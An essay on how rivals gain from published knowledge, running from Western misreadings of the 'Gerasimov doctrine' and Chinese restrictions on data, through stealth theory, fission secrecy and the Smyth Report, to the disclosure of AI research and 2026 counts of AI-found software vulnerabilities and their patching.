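The most basic mistake was to read Gerasimov's description of an enemy's methods as a Russian plan. As the Internet Governance Project points out, he was describing what he thought the United States had done in Libya and during the Arab uprisings, yet commentators presented his remarks as "Putin's plan for Ukraine". When he warned that foreigners could bring down a healthy state by stirring up protest, he was mainly telling his readers what he feared. Commentators who misread him missed this useful information about Russia.

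Readers also treated one author's views as the state's. Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, traces Gerasimov's ideas to two other officers, Sergey Chekinov and Sergey Bogdanov, who had been developing them in joint publications since the late 2000s. The president approves Russia's official military doctrine, and a new version came out in December 2014. Riddle's *Russia’s armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine* treats the general as a representative of official military opinion who wrote none of its main doctrine. The American commission that inferred a Chinese space strategy from a junior officer's essay had made the same error. It was more excusable in Gerasimov's case, because a chief of staff speaks with some authority.

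A third mistake was mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks like oneself. In Fridman's account, Western analysts read Gerasimov through their own concept of "hybrid warfare", a blend of regular troops, irregular fighters, propaganda and cyberattacks, and so missed a dispute inside Russia. Many Russian politicians had come to believe that a country could win conflicts without its army, and Gerasimov wanted them to keep funding the army. Fridman cites the analyst Charles Bartles, who thinks the general chose that newspaper to reach Russia's senior political leaders. Western readers remembered Gerasimov's claim that non-military means now mattered four times as much as military ones, but far fewer noticed that he also insisted the role of the armed forces was growing.

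Fridman thinks this kind of reading left the West open to repeated surprise. One of his examples is the Armata tank, which Russia paraded in Moscow in 2015. A British intelligence assessment said the tank had caused a sensation, and experts called for urgent upgrades to Western tanks. But a Russian general had announced in 2011 that the tank would be in service by 2015, and said in 2012 that its crew would sit apart from the turret.

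Such examples are easier to find in hindsight. Russian officials also promised weapons that arrived late or never, and an analyst in 2012 couldn't have known which promises to believe. Fridman makes a stronger case about the general direction of Russian policy, comparing three official statements of it. In 2000 Russia claimed the potential for a "worthy place in the world", in 2008 it called itself one of the leading states, and in 2013 it described itself as a counterbalance in international affairs. Few Western experts expected it to intervene in Syria two years later.

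The "doctrine" did have some basis, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) treats it as a real operational concept within a broader policy that goes back to Yevgeny Primakov, a Russian foreign minister of the 1990s who wanted several great powers to balance the United States. A general who describes an enemy's methods and asks for a response may end up copying them. So analysts were right to search the article for clues in 2014, but wrong to treat it as a plan. Carnegie also warned that the fuss over hybrid tactics was obscuring Russia's conventional military power. Russia bore out that warning in February 2022, when it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine with tanks, artillery and well over 100,000 troops.

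Gerasimov may have made a similar mistake. He saw foreign planning in uprisings that had strong domestic causes, much as Western analysts later saw his planning in Crimea. If so, each side saw the other's supposed plan in events that were at least partly improvised.

Corrections also spread poorly. In March 2019, a year after Galeotti's retraction, a Russian newspaper printed an outline of another Gerasimov speech. Western commentators announced "a new version of the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'", although only one short paragraph of the speech dealt with information and propaganda. Fridman blames a shortage of specialists. He cites a 2015 finding by an American scholarly association that the government had cut funding for critical language training by more than half and nearly abolished advanced research fellowships on Russia.

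### How being read changes what is published

Some American institutions exist to prevent such mistakes about China. The Air Force founded the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) in 2017 to study Chinese air, space and missile forces from public Chinese sources and to publish what it found. War on the Rocks' *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* (2026) describes CASI's translations, which include two editions of the PLA's main text on strategy, its textbook on campaigns and, in March 2026, a text on missile campaigns. With a civilian staff of ten, CASI drew nearly 80,000 visitors to its website in 2025, and they downloaded more than 50,000 reports.

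The Air Force eliminated all ten civilian posts at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, effective October 1, 2026. Military Times' *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute* (2026) reports the service's position that military personnel will continue the mission. The institute's director, Brendan Mulvaney, says that civilians had always done all the research, and that the remaining military posts are two for master sergeants and one for a deputy, which has been vacant for over a year. He attributes the decision to a quota for job cuts and to the institute not teaching students. He didn't know whether its translations would stay online.

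In November the leaders of both parties on the House Select Committee on China asked the Air Force for a briefing (*Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes to China Aerospace Studies*, 2026). The Army, Navy and Marine Corps are keeping their own centres. The Marines' newest publication, *China Military Studies Review* (Marine Corps University Press, 2025), focuses on how Chinese units fight at the tactical and operational levels.

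The institute posted its closure notice on the evening of September 22, and a Chinese news site had reported it by the next afternoon (山猫 2026, *经费停拨，美军对华智库CASI将正式关闭*). Such close attention by Chinese readers creates a problem for anyone who translates a rival's texts in public, because each translation shows the rival's censors which of their publications foreigners find useful.

In 2023 China seems to have acted on such information. In March CNKI, the country's main academic database, told foreign universities that from April 1 it would restrict their access to material including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. In May The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had begun to limit foreign access to data after a run of American think-tank reports drew on Chinese public sources. Some of those reports came from CSET, which had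 used PLA purchasing records to study the army's interest in AI. CNKI cited new rules on sending data abroad, which would have affected it even without the American reports.

The link to foreign readers is weaker for China's February 2025 rules on military information online. According to War on the Rocks, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it wanted to stop false military information and leaks of military secrets. The rules would make sense as a response to foreign analysts, but also as a way to control rumours at home.

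Other sources had already disappeared. *China Military Science*, one of the PLA's two most authoritative journals, appears to have stopped public distribution. The air force and navy newspapers became unavailable several years ago, and the latest defence white paper is more than seven years old. At a recent unofficial meeting, PLA participants suggested to Lyle Morris, who wrote the War on the Rocks article, that no new edition of the main strategy text was coming. But the military's regional commands still use Weibo, a Chinese social network, to post about exercises.

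When a state starts to worry about foreign readers, it harms mutual understanding by withdrawing its candid material first. The textbooks and journals that officers write for one another disappear, leaving the news sites and official statements that foreign analysts have least reason to trust. This isn't confined to China. Morris notes that American institutes increasingly keep their own studies of the PLA from the public.

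Morris wants the Library of Congress to take over the government's translation service and open it to approved universities, non-profit groups and think tanks. Limiting access this way might also make it harder for Chinese officials to see which texts Americans value. He doubts that AI translation can reliably distinguish authoritative guidance from one writer's speculation. The Gerasimov case supports his view that this judgement is needed, because the headline above the translation caused more trouble than the translation itself.

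## How published knowledge becomes a rival's capability

An analyst who misreads a foreign general may never find out, but an engineer who misreads a foreign technical paper learns of the mistake when the device fails. This makes technical writing easier to learn from than doctrine. Even so, most published research never adds anything to a rival's forces, because five things have to happen first:

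1. Somebody on the rival's side finds the text. Nobody will if it sits in an obscure series or in a language that the right department can't read.
2. A reader understands it. Many give up on a hard text before they can tell whether it matters.
3. Somebody with money and authority judges it useful. A junior specialist may see its value and fail to convince a superior.
4. Engineers supply what the text leaves out, such as measurements, computer programs and workshop skills.
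5. They build a system that works, which takes materials, factories and tests.

If a text had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each of the five steps, it would pass all of them about a third of the time. In practice the chances are correlated, because a country with good engineers usually does well at several steps.

### From a Soviet book to an American aircraft

In 1962 a Moscow publisher released a book on how metal objects with sharp edges scatter radio waves. Its author, Pyotr Ufimtsev, was a physicist at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute. A radar wave that hits metal drives electric currents along the surface, and those currents send out new waves, some of which return to the radar. Anyone who can calculate the currents can therefore calculate how visible the object is to radar.

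Exact calculations were possible only for a few simple shapes, so engineers used a shortcut called physical optics. It treats every lit point on the surface as part of an endless flat plate and assumes that no current flows in the shadow. The shortcut is unreliable near edges. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, corrected it by dividing the current into two parts:

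j = j₀ + j₁

j₀ is the current that the shortcut predicts, and j₁ is the extra current caused by a bend or an edge. The extra current mostly flows within about a wavelength of the edge. Ufimtsev could therefore treat a short stretch of any edge as the edge of an infinite wedge, for which mathematicians already had a solution. He worked out what each edge contributed, added it to the shortcut's result, and then allowed for waves that run from one edge to another.

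A designer can tilt an aircraft's flat surfaces to reflect radar waves away from the radar, and much of the remaining reflection then comes from the edges. In the foreword to Ufimtsev's book, L. A. Vaynshteyn pointed out that some of the results were of interest for radar. Soviet officials reportedly let Ufimtsev publish because they saw no significant military value in the work.

The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public release. Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, came across it in the mid-1970s, according to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026). Lockheed had hired him in 1964 for his knowledge of computers, when most aerospace engineers still used slide rules. His boss, Ben Rich, later wrote that only "a nerd's nerd" would have waded through the text, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer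 Whose Work Led to the F-117, Dies*. In a passage from Rich's memoir reproduced in Greenspun's *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016), Overholser explains that the book's author had shown how to calculate the reflections from a wing's surface and from its edge and combine them.

Rich ran the Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects unit, and was looking for something new to offer the Air Force. His predecessor, Kelly Johnson, didn't believe in the idea and said so repeatedly, but Rich put Overholser to work on it.

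Overholser needed much more than the book. He wrote a program, Echo 1, that divided an aircraft into flat panels, calculated the reflection from each part and added up the results. He could also draw on decades of American work, which *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) describes. Since the 1950s the Air Force had paid for research on radar scattering, notably at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and had built test ranges that could measure very faint reflections from models. Another research programme had produced computerised flight controls, which kept the awkward new shapes stable in the air.

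The American stealth programme aimed for a tenfold cut in the range at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, so the designers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller.

Access to the translation doesn't explain which company succeeded. Lockheed and Northrop competed to build the first stealth attack aircraft, and Westwick says that Northrop's team, more than any other, recognised Ufimtsev's theory as a breakthrough. But Lockheed won, and its design became the F-117. Lockheed had put its radar specialists in charge, while Northrop gave aerodynamics specialists more say and ended up with a compromise.

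American designers would probably have developed stealth without the book, though perhaps later. They had their own large programme in the same field, and Ufimtsev was following unclassified American research.

### Why the Soviet Union did not build it first

After the Cold War, Ufimtsev went to teach in California, where someone told him what his work had led to. "Senior Soviet designers were absolutely uninterested in my theories," he replied, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. Victor Chepkin, a Russian engine designer, gives a different account in Air Recognition's *Stealth technology theory and practice in Russian defense industry*. He says Soviet designers studied stealth carefully and decided that it was very expensive and suited only certain missions. At least two design bureaus reportedly built and tested stealth aircraft before a commission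 rejected the technology.

Each man has a reason to prefer his own version, but both may be right about different years. Soviet designers could have ignored the theory in the 1960s and studied it after the Americans showed what it was good for. The Soviet Union also had less need of it, because the world's densest radar defences were Soviet and American aircraft had to get past them.

The Soviets learned of the American programme by 1975, within a year of the first studies, by reading trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. Their military theorists then saw sooner than the Americans did that stealth aircraft with precise weapons could change how wars were fought. Lack of interest therefore can't be the whole explanation. The Soviets understood the idea and its importance, but they still lacked American computers and the ability to manufacture to the fine tolerances required.

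Testing may be a further obstacle. Any country with a good test range can measure reflections from its own aircraft, but it would know less about how an enemy's radar would perform against them in combat. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion article in Asia Times, therefore goes too far when it argues that Russia and China can't know whether their stealth aircraft work because only the United States can fly against proven stealth designs and a rival's best air defences.

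### The silence over fission

In early 1939 physicists found that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and that these might split further atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared a German bomb and tried to keep such results out of print. Weart describes Szilard's plan in *Scientists with a secret*. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the editors would withhold them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

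Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its findings on nuclear fission. The team had already published an important result, doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the familiar argument that researchers may as well publish because somebody else soon will. They want each researcher to ask what rule he or she would like the whole field to follow.

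According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, publication went on freely for about another year. Its readers included Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton in Leningrad, who relied on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, to calculate how much material a bomb would need. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. The historian David Holloway recounts this in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) and adds that the German invasion of June 1941 ended the Soviet work.

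In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed. The editors of the *Physical Review* began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb (APS News, 2024). TIME reported during the war that the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little new research it was free to print.

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He then wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart nuclear research and build a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

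Flerov had correctly inferred from public journals that a secret programme existed, but his letter probably wasn't decisive. Stalin ordered a small project that September, after receiving intelligence about German work on a bomb. Scientists had already urged the government to act, without success. In February 1941 Maslov had made a last attempt to interest the defence commissar in military uses of atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

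The policy of silence alerted one rival to the programme, but it also kept some results from Germany and may have slowed German work. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon, which is cheap and common, would work in a reactor, but they didn't publish the finding. German physicists measured impure carbon, concluded that it wouldn't work, and came to depend on heavy water from a single plant in Norway.

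### The existence-proof effect

Flerov had inferred that other scientists thought a bomb might be possible. After the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, everybody knew that it was. This is an example of the existence-proof effect, in which a rival gains something from learning that a device works, even if it has no idea how.

Suppose a weapon would be worth 100 to a government and a programme to build it would cost 30. The government's scientists see a 25 per cent chance that such a weapon is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that their own engineers could make it. The expected return is 0.25 × 0.6 × 100, or 15, so the programme isn't worth its cost. When another country uses the weapon, the scientists know it is possible, and the expected return rises to 60. The chance that their own engineers could make it is still 60 per cent, because the other country may have better engineers.

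Soviet behaviour fits this quite well. British scientists reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow that October, but nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Holloway says Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the spies' information was too good and might be a trap. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which by 1951 involved more than 600,000 people.

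Hiroshima reduced Stalin's doubts about the physics, but it also showed him that the United States had the weapon. That would have made a Soviet one more valuable to him even if he had never doubted the physics. His decision doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

German physicists provide a clearer case, because they had no programme left to expand. The British were holding ten of them in a country house fitted with hidden microphones when news of the Hiroshima bomb arrived. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it, and was unclear about how much material such a bomb would need. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better calculation. The historian Thomas Powers thinks Heisenberg had already understood the physics and hidden it from the Nazis. If Powers is wrong, the news alone was enough to set Heisenberg on the right track.

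Knowing that a weapon can be built doesn't give a rival the materials to build it. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get enough uranium, and it didn't find large deposits in eastern Germany until 1946.

### The Smyth Report and the Nth Country Experiment

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released Henry Smyth's account of the atomic bomb project. The army had let him include material that it thought competent scientists could work out for themselves before long. A Soviet publisher soon printed about 30,000 copies in Russian.

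Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet bomb project. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), stresses that Soviet managers could give the report to engineers who weren't allowed to see stolen documents. Rebecca Press Schwartz, in a 2008 Princeton dissertation, showed that security rules had led Smyth to emphasize physics, much of which was already public, over the chemistry, metallurgy and weapons engineering that were harder to reproduce. Holloway puts more weight on espionage and on the strong physics community that the Soviet Union had built before the war. He thinks the country could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly.

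These views can be reconciled. An overview with few technical details can still be valuable to the manager of a huge project, because it shows which of several expensive methods have worked. It would help much less with the daily problems of running a plant.

The Americans repeated the fission mistake on a small scale. The first version of the report mentioned a problem in running the plutonium reactors, and the later edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the deletion.

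In 1946 some American physicists defended their book by saying that any physicist, "American, English, Russian, French, Indian or Chinese", could have worked out its contents from the Smyth Report and recent journals, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, later tested a stronger version of this claim. In the Nth Country Experiment, from 1964 to 1967, it asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They chose the harder of the two basic types because the easier one seemed too simple to prove anything. The laboratory judged their design credible.

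The experiment showed that secrecy about basic design was a weak barrier to a country with a few good physicists, but not that such a country could build the bomb. The physicists didn't have to obtain uranium or plutonium or make any parts. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and weapons specialists sent back the likely result. A real newcomer would have had to build the equipment and repeat the failures. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb could work.

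The Soviet figures suggest how large the missing part was. Of the 600,000 people in the programme in 1951, only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb material. Most of the others searched for uranium, mined it or constructed buildings.

### What plans leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers said that computer programs and written reports couldn't replace judgement. Designers acquired that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if a generation passed without any such work, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, even if every document survived.

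The time it took to copy the atomic bomb is part of the evidence that documents and the memory of a few participants are not enough to build one. If they were, copying should have been much quicker than inventing. The United States needed a little over three years for its main effort. The Soviet Union needed four, even with detailed descriptions of the American design from spies. Britain needed about five, even though it had sent scientists to work on the American project.

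This comparison can't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the copiers also had fewer resources. Much of the Soviet Union was in ruins and it was short of uranium, so it might have needed four years even with perfect instructions. The Nth Country Experiment also counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument, since beginners produced a credible design. But the design was crude and only on paper, and much more work would be needed to produce a light, reliable weapon that an air force would trust.

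The case is more persuasive for modern aircraft. Kelly Johnson claimed that the Soviets couldn't have built his SR-71 spy plane even from its blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. The history of stealth supports this boast, which proves little on its own. Some radar-absorbing materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity, and one Lockheed manager thought they behaved as if they had a metabolism. Both companies kept designers and production workers in the same building so that workers could tell designers which parts were impossible to make.

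Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has become harder over the past century because weapons have become far more complex. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had a comparable ship in service within about four years. It had suitable shipyards and steelworks, and much of what it needed to know was visible or for sale. China has had more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite a long campaign of cyber-espionage. China's J-20 fighter first flew in 2011 and entered service with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli note that the F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has 1.7 million. In their view, stolen files cannot contain all the knowledge needed to make such a system work, because that knowledge is spread among thousands of specialists in many organisations.

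China has since made progress that this argument doesn't predict well. It has replaced the Russian engines with its own, and in December 2024 observers photographed two new tailless combat aircraft in flight. The barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe seems to only delay a rich and determined rival by years, but it may permanently stop a country with a weaker aircraft industry.

### Software and AI

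Leaked software can be used much sooner than a leaked blueprint for an aircraft such as the F-117, because a copy works as well as the original. The person who writes a program to break into a computer has already solved the practical problems, and others can run it without understanding how it works. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries.

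How easily a rival can use published AI research depends much on what the researchers release, which can range from a basic insight to detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper without code is harder to apply, but that it often leads others to do work that makes it easier. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 but described how the model worked. Two master's students at Brown University used that description to train their own version, which they released by August 2019. They wanted to show that withholding the model was futile, and at that scale they were largely right.

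Training a leading model now takes far more computing power, and companies describe their methods in less detail, but rivals can still benefit from learning that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that more of this training improved the results, but it gave few details. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so nobody outside the company can say how much time OpenAI's announcement saved it. But o1's results gave any laboratory that had doubted the approach good reason to invest in it.

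DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it without repeating the training. Its paper also described two methods that the company had tried without success. Papers tend to leave out this kind of know-how, which engineers usually get from colleagues.

AI models can supply some of the missing know-how. An engineer who found Ufimtsev's book today could ask a model to translate it, explain the mathematics and write a first version of Echo 1. If the results looked strange, the engineer could also ask the model what had gone wrong, which isn't possible with a book. The British institute's finding that AI helps non-experts with laboratory work suggests that this kind of help extends beyond software.

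Published knowledge is least useful where skill depends on practice with materials and machines. A welder can use an AI model to learn how to weld titanium, but still has to practise, and the factory still needs the equipment. Similarly, a rival that learned exactly how to train a leading AI model would still need thousands of advanced chips and engineers able to keep them running together for weeks. If it obtained the finished weights instead, it would need only enough chips to run the model.

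## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

The staff who run a network can read a paper on how to break into it and may fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. Publication can therefore make the publisher's side safer even when a rival also learns from it, provided that the defenders gain more.

Experts in different fields have long given opposite advice about disclosing security information. Computer security specialists say there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its flaws and help repair them. Armed forces prefer the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when each slogan is right.

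Swire, a legal scholar, argued that programmers can't keep software flaws hidden for long, and that they adapt their code once they know about them. By contrast, an army that has laid a minefield has little to learn from outsiders, so it gains nothing by publishing the map. Swire also considered how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A hacker can probe a copy of a program thousands of times and learn from every failure, so secrecy soon stops protecting the program. Someone talking on a tapped telephone gets no hint of the tap, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire thought secrecy very useful in surveillance.

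Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, mapped the American fibre-optic network from public sources and found its choke points. His findings would have been useful to terrorists, but they also showed cheap ways to make the network less fragile. Congress's audit office published reports on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants, and these helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. The plants' owners may well have known about the weaknesses already, so publication helped mainly by putting pressure on them. Shapiro and Siegel concluded that the effect of publication depends on how likely the attackers are to have the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to get weaknesses fixed.

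### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news.

Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his team published one in full, he accepted that they carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to them to build protections. A University of Washington team thought defenders should study what an attacker would do, so it designed a model called Grover to write fake news and published the code. Aaron Gokaslan,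 one of the two students who copied GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper in response to this dispute. They thought AI researchers were adopting conclusions that might hold only for software flaws. A software maker with a month's notice can often fix a flaw with a patch, a small change to the program, but there is no similar fix for people's willingness to believe a well-written news story.

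### Five factors

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed comparing what a publication does for attackers with what it does for defenders, using five factors.

How much publication helps attackers or defenders depends on whether they would have the knowledge anyway. Facebook employs many AI researchers, so a paper on misusing AI on its platform may tell the company nothing new. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and redundant when there is a single obvious way to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe also caution against considering only the most capable attackers when judging how much publication helps attackers. A state's disinformation agency could perhaps build its own text generator, but many smaller groups could not.

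Attackers' absorptive capacity depends partly on how easily they can use knowledge of a defence in an attack. The Grover team built a detector for fake articles written by Grover, its language model. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a free copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

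The next factor is how many more people will work on a fix once they hear of the problem. Popular open-source software, whose code anyone can read, can attract many volunteers, but a little-used program may attract none.

For publication to favour defenders, a fix must also be possible. Some weaknesses are superficial, but others lie in the basic design or allow attacks too powerful for any defence. A drone can approach an oil plant from any direction, so the owner can't just block its path. If scientists in the 1960s had published work on enriching uranium, India and Pakistan would both have been better able to destroy each other's cities, without being better able to protect their own.

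Finally, the fix has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can change its code once for every user, but people's habits are much harder to change. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and this worked because people recognise one another by voice. It would burden everyone to stop relying on voices in this way.

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the factors favor publishing AI research less, and that publishing it would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider economic growth, scientific progress or public oversight, so a paper could reduce security and still be worth publishing.

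### The Goldilocks zone

Publication most helps readers who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

Let *a* be the chance that a reader already has the knowledge, and *k* the chance that a reader without it could learn it from the publication and use it. Publication then raises the reader's chance of having usable knowledge by (1 − *a*)*k*. The table uses invented figures.

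| Reader | *a* | *k* | Gain, (1 − *a*)*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Competent engineer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Leading laboratory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Which readers gain from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, even very strong readers gain from it. A finished program for exploiting a software flaw can be useful to beginners too. AI researchers often publish several kinds of knowledge together. The scientific idea mostly helps strong laboratories, the code helps weaker programmers, and the trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Withholding the weights may therefore stop a small group while making little difference to a rival state.

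### A worked example

As an illustration, let *H* be the harm that an attacker would do with the knowledge if nobody built a new defence, and let *a* be the chance that the attacker has the knowledge before publication. The expected harm is then *aH*. If publication gives the knowledge to an attacker who lacks it with probability *k*, the attacker's chance of having it rises to *b* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. But publication also leads to defences that prevent a share *d* of the harm, so the expected harm after publication is *b*(1 − *d*)*H*.

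| Case | *a* | *k* | *d* | Harm before | Harm after | *d* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5*H* | 0.24*H* | 0.38 |
| Technique that is hard to counter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2*H* | 0.54*H* | 0.67 |
| Strong rival | 0.9 | 0.9 | any | 0.9*H* | 0.99(1 − *d*)*H* | 0.09 |

Publishing the software flaw cuts the expected harm by about half, even though it raises the attacker's chance of knowing about the flaw from 0.5 to 0.8. Publishing the technique that is hard to counter nearly triples the harm. The strong rival very probably has the knowledge already, so publication is worthwhile even if the defence prevents only a tenth of the harm. The same text can therefore be safe to publish when the main threat is a leading power but dangerous when the main threat is a moderately skilled group.

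The formula leaves out a third choice, telling only the people who can fix the flaw. If the maker fixed it just as well after a private report, the attacker's chance would stay at 0.5 and the expected harm would be 0.15*H*, lower than with either silence or publication. But a maker who faces no publicity may do nothing, so researchers often report the flaw privately and set a date for publication.

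A larger omission is the time a fix takes. Suppose that *H* is spread evenly over a year and that the fix for the software flaw arrives some months after publication. Until then, the attacker is more likely to know about the flaw and faces no new defence. With the same figures, publication is better than silence only if the fix arrives within about five and a half months. If attackers were more likely to find the flaw themselves, with *a* at 0.8, publication would still be better if the fix took almost ten months.

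The calculation also leaves out the rival's own use of the defence. Chinese companies can install a published patch as easily as American ones. That protects Chinese hospitals and banks, but it may also fix a vulnerability that American intelligence was using. *H* counts only harm to the publisher's side, so a government that values its own spying would have to add the loss of that access. In a military rivalry, a good defence can also make its owner bolder, which was the American objection to missile defence in the 1960s.

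### How quickly defenders repaired flaws in 2026

Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of disclosing software flaws depends on quick patches. AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, its family of models with the strongest hacking skills. The company also scans open-source software and keeps a public record of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the early figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

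| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that software maintainers had patched rose from 6 per cent in May to 12 per cent in November, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled.

Critics put the number of repairs lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 more that maintainers had received reports of. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because VulnCheck used only the entries that the ledger labels as fixed, while Anthropic counts every patch that a maintainer has released.

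The growth in fixes depends heavily on how they are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes since September. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. On either measure, there are far fewer fixes than discoveries.

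Not every report in the backlog describes a real hole, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. Such reports take up defenders' time without making anybody safer. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search of this kind and checks every finding before sending it. He says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of his 120 findings.

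By November, the ledger also covered only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it hasn't had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws.

Large companies have coped better. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In a May update, Anthropic said one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Serious flaws that Mythos found took about two weeks to patch on average, but some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption about quick patches therefore still fits organisations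 with large security teams, but it fits much less well where a few volunteers maintain widely used code.

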